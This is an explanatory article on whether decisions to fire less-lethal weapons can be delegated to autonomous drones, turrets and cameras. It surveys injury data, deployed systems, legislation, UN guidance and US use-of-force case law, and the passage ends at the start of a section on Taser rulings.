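# Delegating less-lethal force decisions to autonomous systems: what the injury record implies

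## Less-lethal weapons and the decisions behind each use

Less-lethal weapons are those that police officers, prison staff and soldiers use to stop or deter people at a lower risk of death than firearms carry. They include batons, water cannon and three types that manufacturers have begun to mount on drones, turrets and security cameras: electroshock weapons such as the Taser, impact projectiles such as rubber bullets, and chemical irritants such as tear gas and pepper spray. The hand-held versions of these three types are ordinary police equipment. *Law Enforcement Use of Less-than-Lethal Weapons* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) analyses a 2020 survey of US state and local agencies, in which 97.7 percent authorised pepper spray, 93.5 percent electroshock weapons and about 61 percent impact projectiles.

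A person has nearly always decided when to fire a less-lethal weapon. Which of the decisions in each use, if any, may people delegate to a machine? And what should they require of that machine, based on an injury record that comes almost entirely from human users?

### Why "less-lethal"

The UN's 1990 principles on police use of force used the term "non-lethal incapacitating weapons". *The use of "less-lethal" weapons*, a UNODC teaching module, explains that few people use the term today because the weapons "can, and do, kill". The US military still uses "non-lethal", and the Congressional Research Service reports that defenders of the term take it to describe a goal, not a guarantee. Most US police agencies found that inadequate and switched to "less-lethal" or "less-than-lethal".

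Less-lethal weapons are hard to define. A definition based on intent would include any weapon whose maker doesn't intend it to kill. A definition based on results needs a cutoff for deaths, which is hard to set because, as a Red Cross surgeon pointed out, some rifles and fragmentation weapons kill only 20 to 25 percent of their casualties. A US military advisory panel once tried to set numerical criteria, including that a weapon incapacitate 98 percent of the people it was used on and kill no more than 0.5 percent, or one in 200.

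The *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019) describes these weapons as carrying a lower risk of death or serious injury than firearms "in the course of expected or reasonably foreseen use". The classification therefore depends heavily on how a weapon is used. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that lethality depends mostly on a weapon's use and only partly on its design, and they prefer to speak of systems "designed to be less lethal". For example, officers are supposed to aim impact projectiles at the legs or lower abdomen, and UN Human Rights warns that projectiles fired from the air or another high position are more likely to strike heads. A machine that changes the angle or range may therefore use a weapon outside the conditions under which it was judged less-lethal.

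The Congressional Research Service notes that officers regularly use less-lethal weapons where a firearm would have been unjustifiable, for instance on people resisting arrest. Sellers nonetheless present these weapons as alternatives to firearms. A machine that fires a dart may save a life when it replaces a gunshot, but it may only add an injury when the alternative was ten more minutes of talking.

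### How each family stops a person

An electroshock weapon typically fires two darts, which trail thin wires back to the device. When both have lodged in skin or clothing, pulses of current run between them. The current stimulates the nerves that control the muscles, as *Electrical effect on probe wounds after long time exposure* describes, and the muscles contract regardless of what the person intends. How well this works depends on the gap between the darts. *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* (Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan, 2022) reports that darts more than about 23 centimetres apart make a person stiffen and fall, while a narrower gap, or the device pressed straight against the body, causes only pain. On the models it describes, the lower dart travels at a downward angle, so the gap grows with distance. A shot from very close may cause only pain, and a shot from beyond six to eight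 metres (the limit varies by model) will not reach. One newer Taser releases a single dart at each pull of the trigger, so the shooter controls the spacing.

Impact projectiles are rounds made of rubber, plastic, foam or bean-bag material. They work "through the pain of impact", according to Physicians for Human Rights' *Lethal in Disguise 2*. Manufacturers design many of them to flatten against the body instead of entering it. This mechanism does not take away control of the muscles. People stop because they are in pain or expect more of it, so someone who does not feel or heed the pain can keep coming.

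Chemical irritants act on pain-sensing nerves in the eyes, airways and skin. *Noxious effects of riot control agents on the ocular surface* (Quiroga-Garza, Ruiz-Lozano and colleagues, 2023) describes how. Capsaicin, the active ingredient of pepper spray, opens a channel in the nerve ending called TRPV1, and CS, the most common tear gas, opens a related one called TRPA1. Calcium flows in, the nerve sends a pain signal to the brain, and nearby nerve endings release substances that inflame the tissue. The eyes water and clamp shut. Tear gas, despite its name, is an aerosol of solid particles, and it drifts with the wind. A user can aim a hand-held spray at one face a few metres away, but canisters and grenades expose everyone in the cloud.

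The families also differ in how their effects end. A shock stops when the current does, and an impact projectile delivers its force when it lands. The effects of an irritant can last up to about three hours, UN Human Rights estimates, though fresh air and cool water shorten that.

### Eleven decisions in a bus shelter

Police Magazine's *Less-Lethal* begins with a man in his thirties sitting in a bus shelter on a hot day, wearing an old army field jacket and holding a hunting knife. Officers arrive and ask him to give up the knife, and he shouts nonsense back. Suppose one officer carries an electroshock weapon and pepper spray, and the encounter ends with a shot. Somebody has to make at least eleven decisions before that shot.

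1. Notice him. A passer-by sees the knife and phones the police.
2. Judge the threat. UN Human Rights counts a threat as imminent only if a reasonable person would expect it to materialise within a split second or, at most, several seconds. A seated man with nobody near him probably falls short of that. The same man walking towards a waiting passenger may not.
3. Consider alternatives. The officers could keep talking, move the other passengers away or send for someone trained in mental health. The law asks whether force is necessary at all.
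4. Warn him. An officer can say what will happen next, or show it, by drawing the weapon, putting the laser dot on his chest or letting the current crackle across the front of the device. Bleetman and colleagues note that any of these may be deterrent enough. Pointing a weapon as a threat already counts as force in the UN guidance.
5. Wait. He needs time to understand and obey, possibly a good deal of it. Officers should put off contact if delay makes violence less likely and endangers nobody.
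6. Choose the weapon. The thick jacket may keep the darts from making contact. Spray in a poorly ventilated shelter carries its own danger, and the spark of an electroshock weapon can ignite some spray solvents.
7. Choose the aim point. The officer wants the darts well apart, and away from the face and, where possible, the front of the chest near the heart.
8. Fire.
9. Judge the effect. Did both darts connect? A man on the ground with locked muscles and a man who is in pain and angrier than before call for different next steps.
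10. Repeat or stop. Many electroshock weapons cut the current automatically, often after five seconds. Another shock needs a fresh reason, since he may have dropped the knife.
11. Give medical aid. UN Human Rights asks for it at the earliest possible moment, and asks officers to tell the medics which weapon they used.

In real encounters, officers do not go through the list in order. The man may put the knife down during the wait or stand up during the warning, and each time the officers have to judge the threat again.

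### Which decisions the machine takes

Part of decision 10 was automated long ago. A timer cuts off the shock after five seconds, with no human judgement about the man on the ground. Other parts of the list could be automated separately just as easily. A camera could be used only for detection, and a loudspeaker could give the warning. Software could keep the weapon aimed at a moving leg while an officer controls the trigger, and a system could call an ambulance after every shot, whoever fired it.

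Calling a drone "autonomous" tells a buyer very little unless the seller also says which decisions the word covers. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) treats autonomy as a spectrum across functions such as sensing, identifying and engaging. Lundgren and Wood want every definition to name the functions, using the military's six-step chain of find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They worry much less about a machine that follows a target a human has already identified than about one that finds the target and hands over the tracking. For police work, the chain lacks steps for considering alternatives, warning, waiting and medical aid, so an engineer who adapts a military system starts without them.

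Lundgren and Wood also insist that machines only execute processes and never decide anything in the moral or legal sense. That seems right. Applied to a machine, "decide" can only mean that the software's output determines the outcome and no human rules on the case.

For the decision to fire, four arrangements are possible.

| Arrangement | Who picks out the person | Who takes the decision to fire |
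|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled | A human at a distance | The same human, perhaps with software that helps to aim |
| Human-approved | Software | A human, who must say yes before each shot |
| Human-supervised | Software | Software, while a human watches and can stop it |
| Fully autonomous | Software | Software, with no human in a position to step in |

A remote-controlled or human-approved weapon does not fire if its operator faints, but a human-supervised or fully autonomous one still does. Writers on military systems make similar distinctions with the phrases human "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", which *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) sets out. "In the loop" covers both remote control and human approval, so the phrase does not distinguish between targets picked by the operator and targets picked by the software. An operator who sees only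 a red box around a man and approves has relied on the software's judgement of the threat.

The most cited official definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. Human-supervised systems therefore count as autonomous, which is sensible because no human has made a decision about the particular person. Everyday usage is looser. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely conflate "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" weapons.

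Supervision can also provide less control than it appears to. *Warfare* (2026) treats the difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons as one of degree, since the designers of a sentry gun may allow a human to intervene even though the gun works faster than anyone can follow. With less-lethal weapons, control also depends on the type of weapon. A supervisor might cut a five-second shock short but cannot recall an impact projectile after it is fired.

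UN Human Rights warns that delivering force from a distance is likely to reduce the chance of assessing a situation properly and resolving it without violence. This applies even to remote control, where a human makes every decision. In the bus shelter, it would mean less chance to talk and wait.

### Reading the numbers

Published injury rates for these weapons vary a great deal, partly because researchers use different denominators, the totals by which they divide the number of injuries. In an invented example, police fire 400 impact projectiles, 200 of which each hit a different person. Twenty of those people are seriously injured, and 25 go to hospital, including all 20. The rate of serious injury can correctly be given as 5 percent of shots, 10 percent of people struck or 80 percent of hospital patients.

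Physicians for Human Rights found 2,190 people with impact-projectile injuries in six years of medical literature. This proves that the harm happens but gives no injury rate, because uninjured people rarely appear in medical journals. Police records can supply the missing denominator. Officers in England and Wales fired electroshock darts on nearly 3,250 occasions in the year to March 2021, according to Bleetman and colleagues. Adding the occasions when officers only drew and aimed would lower the calculated injury rate without making anyone safer.

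A risk ratio is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another. Suppose officers also spray 300 people with an irritant, once each, and seriously injure 15 of them, or 5 percent. The projectile's risk ratio against the spray is then 2 if we count people struck and 1 if we count shots. Reviews that compare weapon families, such as *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025), depend on choices of this kind. Their results also reflect how officers choose weapons, which is not at random. If officers keep one weapon for the most violent encounters, the violence of those encounters accounts for part of its injury rate.

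A false positive occurs when the system classes a harmless person as a threat. A low false-positive rate can be badly misleading because its denominator is all the harmless people scanned, rather than all the people flagged. If a camera watches 100,000 people, ten of whom are dangerous, it might flag nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in every thousand of the rest, about 100 people. The seller could truthfully quote a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, even though about 100 of the 109 people flagged were harmless.

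## Armed robots and drones in use, and the laws on them

One way to classify an armed machine is to ask whether a person or the software makes each of the eleven decisions in the bus shelter example. The answers are quite different for four systems that appeared between 2022 and 2026. Soldiers have fired one at people, schools are installing another, and most public information about the other two comes from their makers' announcements.

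### Smart Shooter's turrets in the West Bank

In 2022 the Israeli army mounted two robotic guns on a guard tower above Al Arub, a crowded Palestinian refugee camp in the southern West Bank, and placed others in the city of Hebron. The guns fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, a kind of impact projectile. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*, soldiers sit inside the tower and fire at selected targets by pressing a button. Michal Mor, chief executive of the maker, Smart Shooter, says a human always chooses both the target and the ammunition. A soldier can follow one person in a crowd and lock the gun onto a particular part of that person's body. The software tracks the target, and the gun fires only after the software has assessed wind speed, distance and velocity.

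That makes the turret a remote-controlled system, except that the software times the shot after the soldier orders it. A delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters. But if the software can wait several seconds for a clean shot, the person may have dropped the stone before the gun fires, leaving the soldier's judgement of the threat out of date. A buyer should ask how long the software can wait and whether the soldier can cancel the shot in the meantime.

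The army said it was still testing the system and loaded it only with weapons it calls "nonlethal". It said the turrets keep soldiers out of danger, make soldiers easier to supervise and let them aim at "less sensitive" parts of the body. But residents of Al Arub said the guns fire without warning and have repeatedly covered the hillside camp in gas, so that one shopkeeper no longer opens doors or windows. A 19-year-old student described almost nightly clashes in which the gun fired gas up and down the hill, "even faster than the soldiers". In Hebron, the activist Issa Amro said people feared the guns could be misused or hacked with nobody held accountable, and resented what they saw as a weapons test on civilians.

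Both accounts could be true. The army's case rests on precise aim, which matters for a sponge round, but most of the complaints are about gas, which can spread to neighbours however precisely it is fired. If the residents are right that there was no warning, the turrets also show that a soldier at the trigger can skip the earlier steps on the list, such as warning people and waiting for them to obey, just as software can.

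The turret is presumably less-lethal because of its ammunition, since Smart Shooter advertises its aiming equipment as increasing the "accuracy, lethality, and situational awareness of small arms". Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper who works at a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that automated systems might reduce violence. He also thought that without international norms, somebody would eventually equip them to use deadly force.

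### PaintCam Eve

In spring 2024, the Slovenian company OZ-IT announced PaintCam Eve, a home security camera that fires paintballs or, optionally, tear gas pellets. The owner uses an app to mark people as friend or foe, and the camera compares each face it detects with that list. According to The Next Web's *Intruders beware* (2024), it plays a spoken warning to strangers that they are not authorised and have "five seconds to leave the property". In the promotional video, a stranger fails to leave in time and the camera automatically shoots him in the chest, according to Popular Science's *Startup pitches a paintball-armed, AI-powered home security camera*.

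Here the software handles most of the steps on the list. It detects the person, issues the warning, times the wait, aims and fires. It checks whether the owner has approved the person's face, not whether the person is a threat. Nearly everyone who walks up to a house without being approved is harmless, such as a delivery driver or a neighbour's child looking for a ball. Even with flawless face recognition, then, most of the people the camera warned would be false positives. The countdown also doesn't allow for someone who is deaf, doesn't speak the language or is too frightened to move, and the man in the bus shelter would probably still have been shouting when it ran out.

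The same camera also moves between three of the four arrangements for the decision to fire. It is human-approved when a stranger stands beside someone it recognises, because it then prompts the owner to decide. The video shows a father sparing his daughter's boyfriend this way. When a stranger is alone and the owner is watching the live stream, the system is at best human-supervised, and only if the owner can switch it off within five seconds. When the owner is asleep, it is fully autonomous. Anyone classifying a system needs to know what makes it change arrangement and who would notice.

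The company planned three versions. According to Popular Science, only the most expensive, Eve Pro, would have face recognition. The middle version could tell animals apart, and the basic one offered "smart security" and an on/off switch in the app. A version without face recognition would have even less basis for choosing whom to shoot.

OZ-IT planned to open a Kickstarter campaign on 23 April 2024. Both outlets wrote before that date and described a website and an advertisement. The company had not yet announced a price or a release date. Eve is good evidence that a small company thought it could sell an autonomous less-lethal weapon to householders, but citing it as a weapon in use would require finding a customer who owns one.

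### Mithril Defense's school drones

Mithril Defense, a company in Austin, Texas, makes small plastic drones that are kept in boxes inside schools. When a teacher sees an attacker and presses a panic button or uses an app, a company pilot flies the drones remotely. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters*, the drones can flash strobes, sound sirens, spray pepper gel, or ram the attacker at 60 miles per hour. They can also break windows to get in.

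At least nine schools were due to have these drones in the 2026–27 school year: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Deltona High School in Florida, with about 1,700 students, was the first to install them. Florida's pilot programme cost $557,000, or about $186,000 for each of its three schools, and the state then approved another $564,000 for the following school year. In October, *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) still described reaching an attacker within 15 seconds as the company's aim. By then the company had tried the drones in simulations, and as of summer 2026 nobody had used them in a real shooting.

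This system is remote-controlled. A teacher raises the alarm, and a pilot judges the threat, chooses the means and fires. The difficulty is that the pilot may know very little about the scene. Curtis Lavarello, who heads a school security consultancy, worries that a pilot might hit a fleeing student or, after a false alarm, mistake a police officer for the attacker. The company stresses speed because, according to its founder, Justin Marston, most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, but acting faster leaves the pilot less time to identify the people involved.

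Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, asks in *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (2026) what happens if the attacker shoots at the drone while people are running away behind it. The online demonstrations EFF has seen mostly show drones crashing into stationary mannequins. The injury record for impact projectiles is also a poor guide to the injuries ramming would cause. Both work by a blow, but a drone may strike any part of the body with its frame or propellers.

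Florida plans to count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times and survey students, parents and staff on whether they feel safer. It will almost certainly learn nothing about shooters, because school shootings are so rare. The Inquirer cites a count of 435 US school shootings since 1999, roughly 16 a year. If these were spread evenly over about 100,000 public schools, a group of nine schools would average one shooting in about 700 years. Even at three times that rate, it would average one in more than 200 years. Any use of the drones is therefore likely to be against something else. Marston says that they would not break up a schoolyard fight but could step in if a student pulled a knife.

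### Axon's Taser drone

In June 2022 Axon, which makes the Taser, proposed a remote-controlled drone armed with one in response to school shootings. EFF reported at the time that Axon's ethics board had voted against the project. According to the Inquirer, the board worried that the drones would stun innocent students or that hackers would abuse them. Board members then resigned en masse, and Axon halted development.

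EFF predicted that police would end up using such drones beyond mass shootings, to shock people for vandalism, petty theft or running away from the drone. It also pointed out that a person might not hear the drone's commands, or might be too confused by a floating robot to follow them. All of these objections to the Axon drone apply even if a human makes every decision.

Axon's halt was voluntary, and the company can reverse it. Looking back in June 2026, EFF called the halt a "pause". It also quoted Adam Bry, chief executive of Skydio, one of the largest US suppliers of police drones. Bry had said on a podcast that Skydio was wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and that it was "misguided" for a company to write such bans. He was speaking about military use, but EFF reasonably concludes that the absence of armed police drones has depended more on suppliers'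 ethics than on law.

### The systems side by side

According to the governor of California, police sometimes use a remotely operated robot with less-lethal force to drive out armed suspects who have barricaded themselves in. A South African company has marketed a drone, which fires plastic rounds, to mining companies facing strikes.

| System | What software decides | What people decide | Arrangement |
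|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Shooter turret (2022) | How to keep the gun on the target; the instant of the shot | Whom to target, which ammunition, which part of the body, whether to fire | Remote-controlled |
| PaintCam Eve (announced 2024) | Whether the face is on the list, when to warn, how long to wait, where to aim, whether to fire | The list of faces and the ammunition, in advance; whether to fire when a stranger stands beside a known person | Human-approved, human-supervised or fully autonomous, depending on who is present and whether the owner is watching |
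| Mithril school drone (2026) | None of the decisions about force | A teacher raises the alarm; a pilot takes the rest | Remote-controlled |
| Axon Taser drone (proposed 2022) | None announced | An operator takes them all | Remote-controlled |
| Police robot at a barricade | None of the decisions about force | An operator takes them all | Remote-controlled |

Only the paintball camera is autonomous, and its maker intended it for householders, not for police, soldiers or schools. The other machines are relevant because they already automate parts of using force or let an operator do them remotely. A turret that can keep its aim on a moving leg would become fully autonomous if software also chose whom to target.

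### Laws that stop at deadly force

In 2015, North Dakota passed what is probably the best-known law on armed police drones. The bill mainly required police to get a warrant before using a drone for surveillance, and it originally banned all weapons on drones. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *New North Dakota law allows police to weaponize drones* recounts how a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry got the wording changed at the last minute so that the ban no longer covered "less lethal" weapons. The law therefore allowed police to arm drones with Tasers and tear gas.

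A law that allows "less-lethal" weapons on drones makes a weapon's legality depend on a classification developed for officers standing on the ground.

San Francisco's rule has a similar gap. The background was a 2016 standoff in Dallas, where police killed a sniper with a robot carrying explosives, the first time US police had killed a suspect with a robot. In late 2022 San Francisco's supervisors approved a policy that let the city's police use robots for deadly force (Har and Lauer, 2022, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*). After an outcry, they voted unanimously for what The Robot Report describes as a temporary ban. The dispute was about killing, although people often cite San Francisco as the city that banned armed robots. EFF now tells other cities that following San Francisco's lead is "not enough", because a good rule would also have to cover pepper spray,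 rubber bullets, Tasers and ramming.

### Proposals that cover less-lethal weapons

*Police Robots*, a model framework for legislators from the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University, covers ground robots and drones and calls for a moratorium on all robotic force. Police agencies could not arm a robot for use against a person, use one to physically threaten somebody, or use one in any way "reasonably likely to cause death or injury", which would include ramming someone with an unarmed drone. A separate clause forbids deliberately touching a person with a robot or blocking their way, except to protect that person in a search and rescue or to keep people away from a hazard.

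The Policing Project acknowledges that a robot might let officers use an irritant from a safe distance where they would otherwise have used a gun. But it worries that officers will use force more readily on someone they see on a screen, and that robots could misfire or be hacked. It recommends a moratorium because police oversight is currently too weak and officers are too well shielded from liability, and because researchers know too little about what armed robots do to people. The problems with oversight and liability would remain even if the engineering were perfect. The Policing Project suggests that a task force could use the moratorium to set criteria for safety and accuracy, work out which safeguards must come first, and propose removing immunity where recklessness or negligence leads to injury.

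EFF goes further than a temporary moratorium. In June 2026 it called for a ban on any bodily harm by police drones or robots, lethal or less-lethal, and for cities and states to stop buying armed ones. Multi-purpose machines would need a restriction too, since a drone bought to film accidents can later carry a canister. In 2021 New York City considered a narrower bill to stop its police from using armed robots or threatening people with them. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended that bill as a model.

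The most detailed text is the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, which would make it a crime for almost anyone to make, sell, own or operate a robotic device with a weapon on it. A first offence would carry at least 18 months in custody. The bill's definition of a weapon names chemical irritants and impact projectiles. It does not name electroshock weapons, but the bill also covers any device designed to cause "incapacitation", which includes them.

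The exception for police allows an armed robot only for dealing with explosives, for destroying property when somebody is in imminent danger of being killed or badly hurt, and for related testing and training. Under this exception, an officer could use a robot to blow a door open during a hostage-taking, but not to spray the hostage-taker. The Daily Hampshire Gazette made the exception sound wider when it wrote that police could still use armed robots "for bomb disposal or imminent threats", and the law firm Mintz (2026) gave clients a similar summary. A separate clause forbids anyone, including officials, to use a robot to physically restrain a person.

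The bill also requires police to report each quarter on every use of an armed robot, stating when it was used, for what purpose, against what target, under which exception and with what warrant. Police do not have to report injuries. They also do not have to say whether a person or the software decided to fire, so a reader of the reports could not tell a remote-controlled system from an autonomous one.

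This bill would make Mithril's school drones illegal, since they carry an irritant and the bill has no exception for schools. The attorney general may grant waivers "solely for educational or entertainment purposes", but attacking an intruder is unlikely to qualify. It is less clear whether the bill covers the paintball camera. A robotic device must be able to move, navigate or fly, and to work at a distance from whoever controls or supervises it. The camera is fixed to a wall but its barrel swivels, so a court could decide either way. The drafters clearly had drones and robot dogs in mind, but it would be unfortunate if the law left out the camera, since it is the only one of these machines that chooses its own targets.

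The Massachusetts House passed *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. Sponsors had filed similar bills in every session since 2017. The Legislature's page for the bill shows it with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means on 16 July, two weeks before the formal session ended. It still needed a Senate vote and the governor's signature.

### Why the bills fail

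In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 2681, which would have banned armed robots with no exception for police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because, he wrote, officers sometimes need "remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" against armed and barricaded suspects (Police Magazine, 2024).

Bills in other states have differed on whether to make exceptions for the police. The New York State Assembly's *NYS Assemblyman Clyde Vanel and Senator Jeremy Cooney Introduce NYS Responsible Robotics* describes a 2024 bill that would have banned armed robots but allowed what it calls lifesaving uses by law enforcement. A later New York proposal covered even unarmed police robots that "may potentially cause injury", according to the magazine Governing. A Montana bill included local police in its ban, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

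Newsom's objection concerns a robot controlled by a human. The Policing Project's text, EFF's proposal and the Massachusetts bill all treat that robot the same as one that picks its own target. The Massachusetts bill does so expressly, by covering devices that act on "commands or in response to sensor data". EFF does so because it expects even remote control to make force more common. But a governor who wants to keep the barricade robot then has to reject the whole bill, including its ban on autonomous force. A narrower law could forbid software from deciding to fire a less-lethal weapon at a person and leave remote control to be debated separately. It would not restrict the turret above Al Arub or the drones at Deltona, but it might pass in a state where the wider ban has failed.

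Rules aimed only at police agencies also fail to cover private operators. The Policing Project's text, which is addressed to the police, would not apply to Mithril's pilots, who work for the company, or to a householder who owns a paintball camera. The Massachusetts bill at least applies to everyone, with exceptions.

### The UN weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and others were able to block negotiations because the convention's 128 member states decide by consensus. The delegates instead gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument,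 and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The Geneva talks are unlikely to settle what a police force may do with a pepper-spray drone. Their mandate covers lethal autonomous weapons, and the dispute was over whether international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already regulates those weapons well enough. Ordinary policing falls outside that law. The West Bank turrets are a borderline case because humanitarian law governs military occupation, but they probably fall outside the mandate, both because they fire gas and sponge rounds and because a soldier chooses each target.

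The talks could still influence police rules indirectly. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous systems that target people. Legislators could apply either idea to less-lethal weapons, since neither depends on whether the target is likely to die. Nine days after the conference closed, EFF published *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, in which Guariglia (2026) discusses the UN talks and warns that no laws protect US residents from police enforcement by armed drones and robots. This is slightly overstated, since North Dakota has a law and San Francisco adopted a ban, but neither would stop police from using a drone armed with pepper spray.

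## What law and police doctrine ask of whoever decides to use force

Few legislatures have passed rules for armed drones or turrets, but police use of force is already subject to more general law. Judges and diplomats wrote that law with human officers in mind, and much of it refers to things people do, such as believing that someone is dangerous, fearing for their own lives or changing their minds when a suspect calms down. Some of these may only describe how officers usually reach a lawful result, which a machine could reach another way, but others may be part of what makes the force lawful.

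### The UN principles

The main international text is the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials, which a UN congress on crime prevention adopted in 1990. UN bodies and human rights courts use it to interpret binding treaties, though it is not itself a treaty. The less-lethal guidance from UN Human Rights builds on it and sets out six principles. The last column below lists the human judgement that each principle seems to assume.

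| Principle | What it asks of police | Judgement it presumes |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Use only authorised weapons, under published rules, for a legitimate policing aim and never as punishment | Knowing what the force is for |
| Precaution | Plan so as to avoid force, and delay contact where waiting is safe | Foreseeing how an encounter may go |
| Necessity | Use force only when no reasonable alternative appears available, and then only the minimum | Thinking of alternatives and trying them |
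| Proportionality | Keep the expected harm in proportion to the threat or offence | Reading what a person intends and weighing it against an injury |
| Non-discrimination | Treat people equally, with extra care for anyone especially vulnerable to the weapon | Noticing that someone is a child, pregnant, frail or ill |
| Accountability | Justify each use of force | Having reasons and being able to give them |

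Officers must meet the necessity test at the moment of firing, even if they already met it when they raised the weapon. As an example of proportionality, UN Human Rights says police may not use force that is likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make a passively resisting person obey. A system breaks this rule if it fires a weapon likely to cause such injury because somebody "failed to comply" within five seconds, however good its sensors are.

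UN Human Rights addresses the guidance to states, police and private security companies, and applies it to soldiers doing police work. It therefore covers Mithril's company pilots and probably the soldiers in the tower at Al Arub. It does not cover householders with a paintball camera, who have to rely on the ordinary law of self-defence.

The UN Human Rights office's (OHCHR) *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) does not seem to have changed since its final publication. The UN library's record lists no later edition. In a June 2025 statement carried by ReliefWeb, UN experts on torture still cited the guidance, alongside the Basic Principles, as the applicable standard.

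### What the guidance allows machines to do

Two paragraphs of the guidance deal with machines. Paragraph 4.1.3 states that the nature of law enforcement limits how far police may deliver force remotely, and calls for "an appropriate measure of human control". UN Human Rights does not define "appropriate", so the wording doesn't settle how much control is enough. Having a person approve each shot would presumably be enough, but having someone switch the system on and leave it unattended probably would not.

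Paragraph 4.2.4, which is closer to the question of delegation, covers less-lethal weapons that deliver force "through remote control, automatically, or autonomously". States should authorise them only if "it can be ensured" that their intended or ordinary use would comply with domestic and international law. UN Human Rights therefore does not ban autonomous less-lethal weapons, but a state that wants one must show that it meets this condition.

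A requirement that lawful use be "ensured" can't sensibly mean zero errors, because no police force can ensure that its human officers always act lawfully. It more plausibly means that lawful use must not depend on luck, or on the machine encountering only the kinds of people its designers anticipated.

The guidance uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for a preferred course of action, and both paragraphs on machines use "should". The nearest "shall" is in paragraph 4.2.3, which forbids states from authorising any less-lethal weapon, whether a baton or a drone, if its expected use would break the rules of law enforcement or create an undue risk of death or serious injury. A seller could therefore fairly cite the guidance as permission, and an opponent could as fairly cite it as a condition that no current product meets.

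In a 2014 United Nations report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, described automatic tear gas systems from a German company that release gas if an intruder ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area. The system responds to a person's location, so in ordinary use it might gas a burglar, but also a firefighter or a night cleaner who doesn't understand the warning. A state could reduce such mistakes by installing the system only in locked vaults, where almost nobody enters by accident. But the same report gives closed spaces as an example of where police should not use tear gas grenades, so the gas may do the most harm where intruders are easiest to identify.

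### The reasonable officer in American law

US courts judge police force mainly under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. The leading case is Graham v. Connor (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out, which made a police officer suspicious, although nothing had happened in the shop. Officers stopped the car, handcuffed Graham, ignored his explanation and threw him headfirst into a police car. He suffered a broken foot and other injuries.

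The Supreme Court left the lower courts to decide whether those officers had broken the law. It told them to judge whether the force was objectively reasonable from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without the benefit of hindsight. Courts should consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to officers or others, and whether the suspect was actively resisting or fleeing. The Court added that officers often have to make split-second judgements in tense and uncertain circumstances, and that the reasonableness test is "not capable of precise definition or mechanical application".

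That last phrase was about judges, but it is also a problem for anyone who wants to turn the test into code. So is the allowance for split-second judgement. Courts excuse some mistakes because a frightened officer had no time to think, whereas the people who choose a machine's firing threshold have months and can consult test results. If the machine shoots a man who was reaching for his phone, it is hard to see why they should get the same allowance. It is unsettled how US courts would treat such a case. They might ask what a reasonable officer would have done in the machine's position, or whether the agency was reasonable to deploy it at all.

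Graham is also more permissive than the UN principles. It requires force to be reasonable, but not to be the least harmful available. A system that satisfies US constitutional law could therefore fail the UN's necessity test.

In Barnes v. Felix (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously held that courts judging an officer's use of force must consider all the circumstances, including earlier events that affect how a reasonable officer would have understood later ones. Officer Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls linked to his rental car. When Barnes began to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired twice into the car, killing him. About two seconds passed between the jump and the first shot. The lower courts had applied a "moment of threat" rule and considered only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for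 his life. The Supreme Court rejected that rule but left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against that officer.

An automated system can easily end up applying the rule that the Court threw out. Suppose a camera system fires when it detects a raised arm holding an object within three metres of another person. It uses perhaps a second of video, and has no information about the ten minutes the man who raised his arm spent calmly carrying a hammer around a building site, or about the guard who shoved him just before. A court would consider all of that afterwards, so a system that uses so little of the encounter will always act on less information than the court uses to judge the shot.

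### Two Taser rulings

Neither Supreme Court case was about a less-lethal weapon, but federal appeals courts have applied Graham to Tasers many times. Two of their rulings are especially relevant because they involved people who were behaving strangely without threatening anyone.

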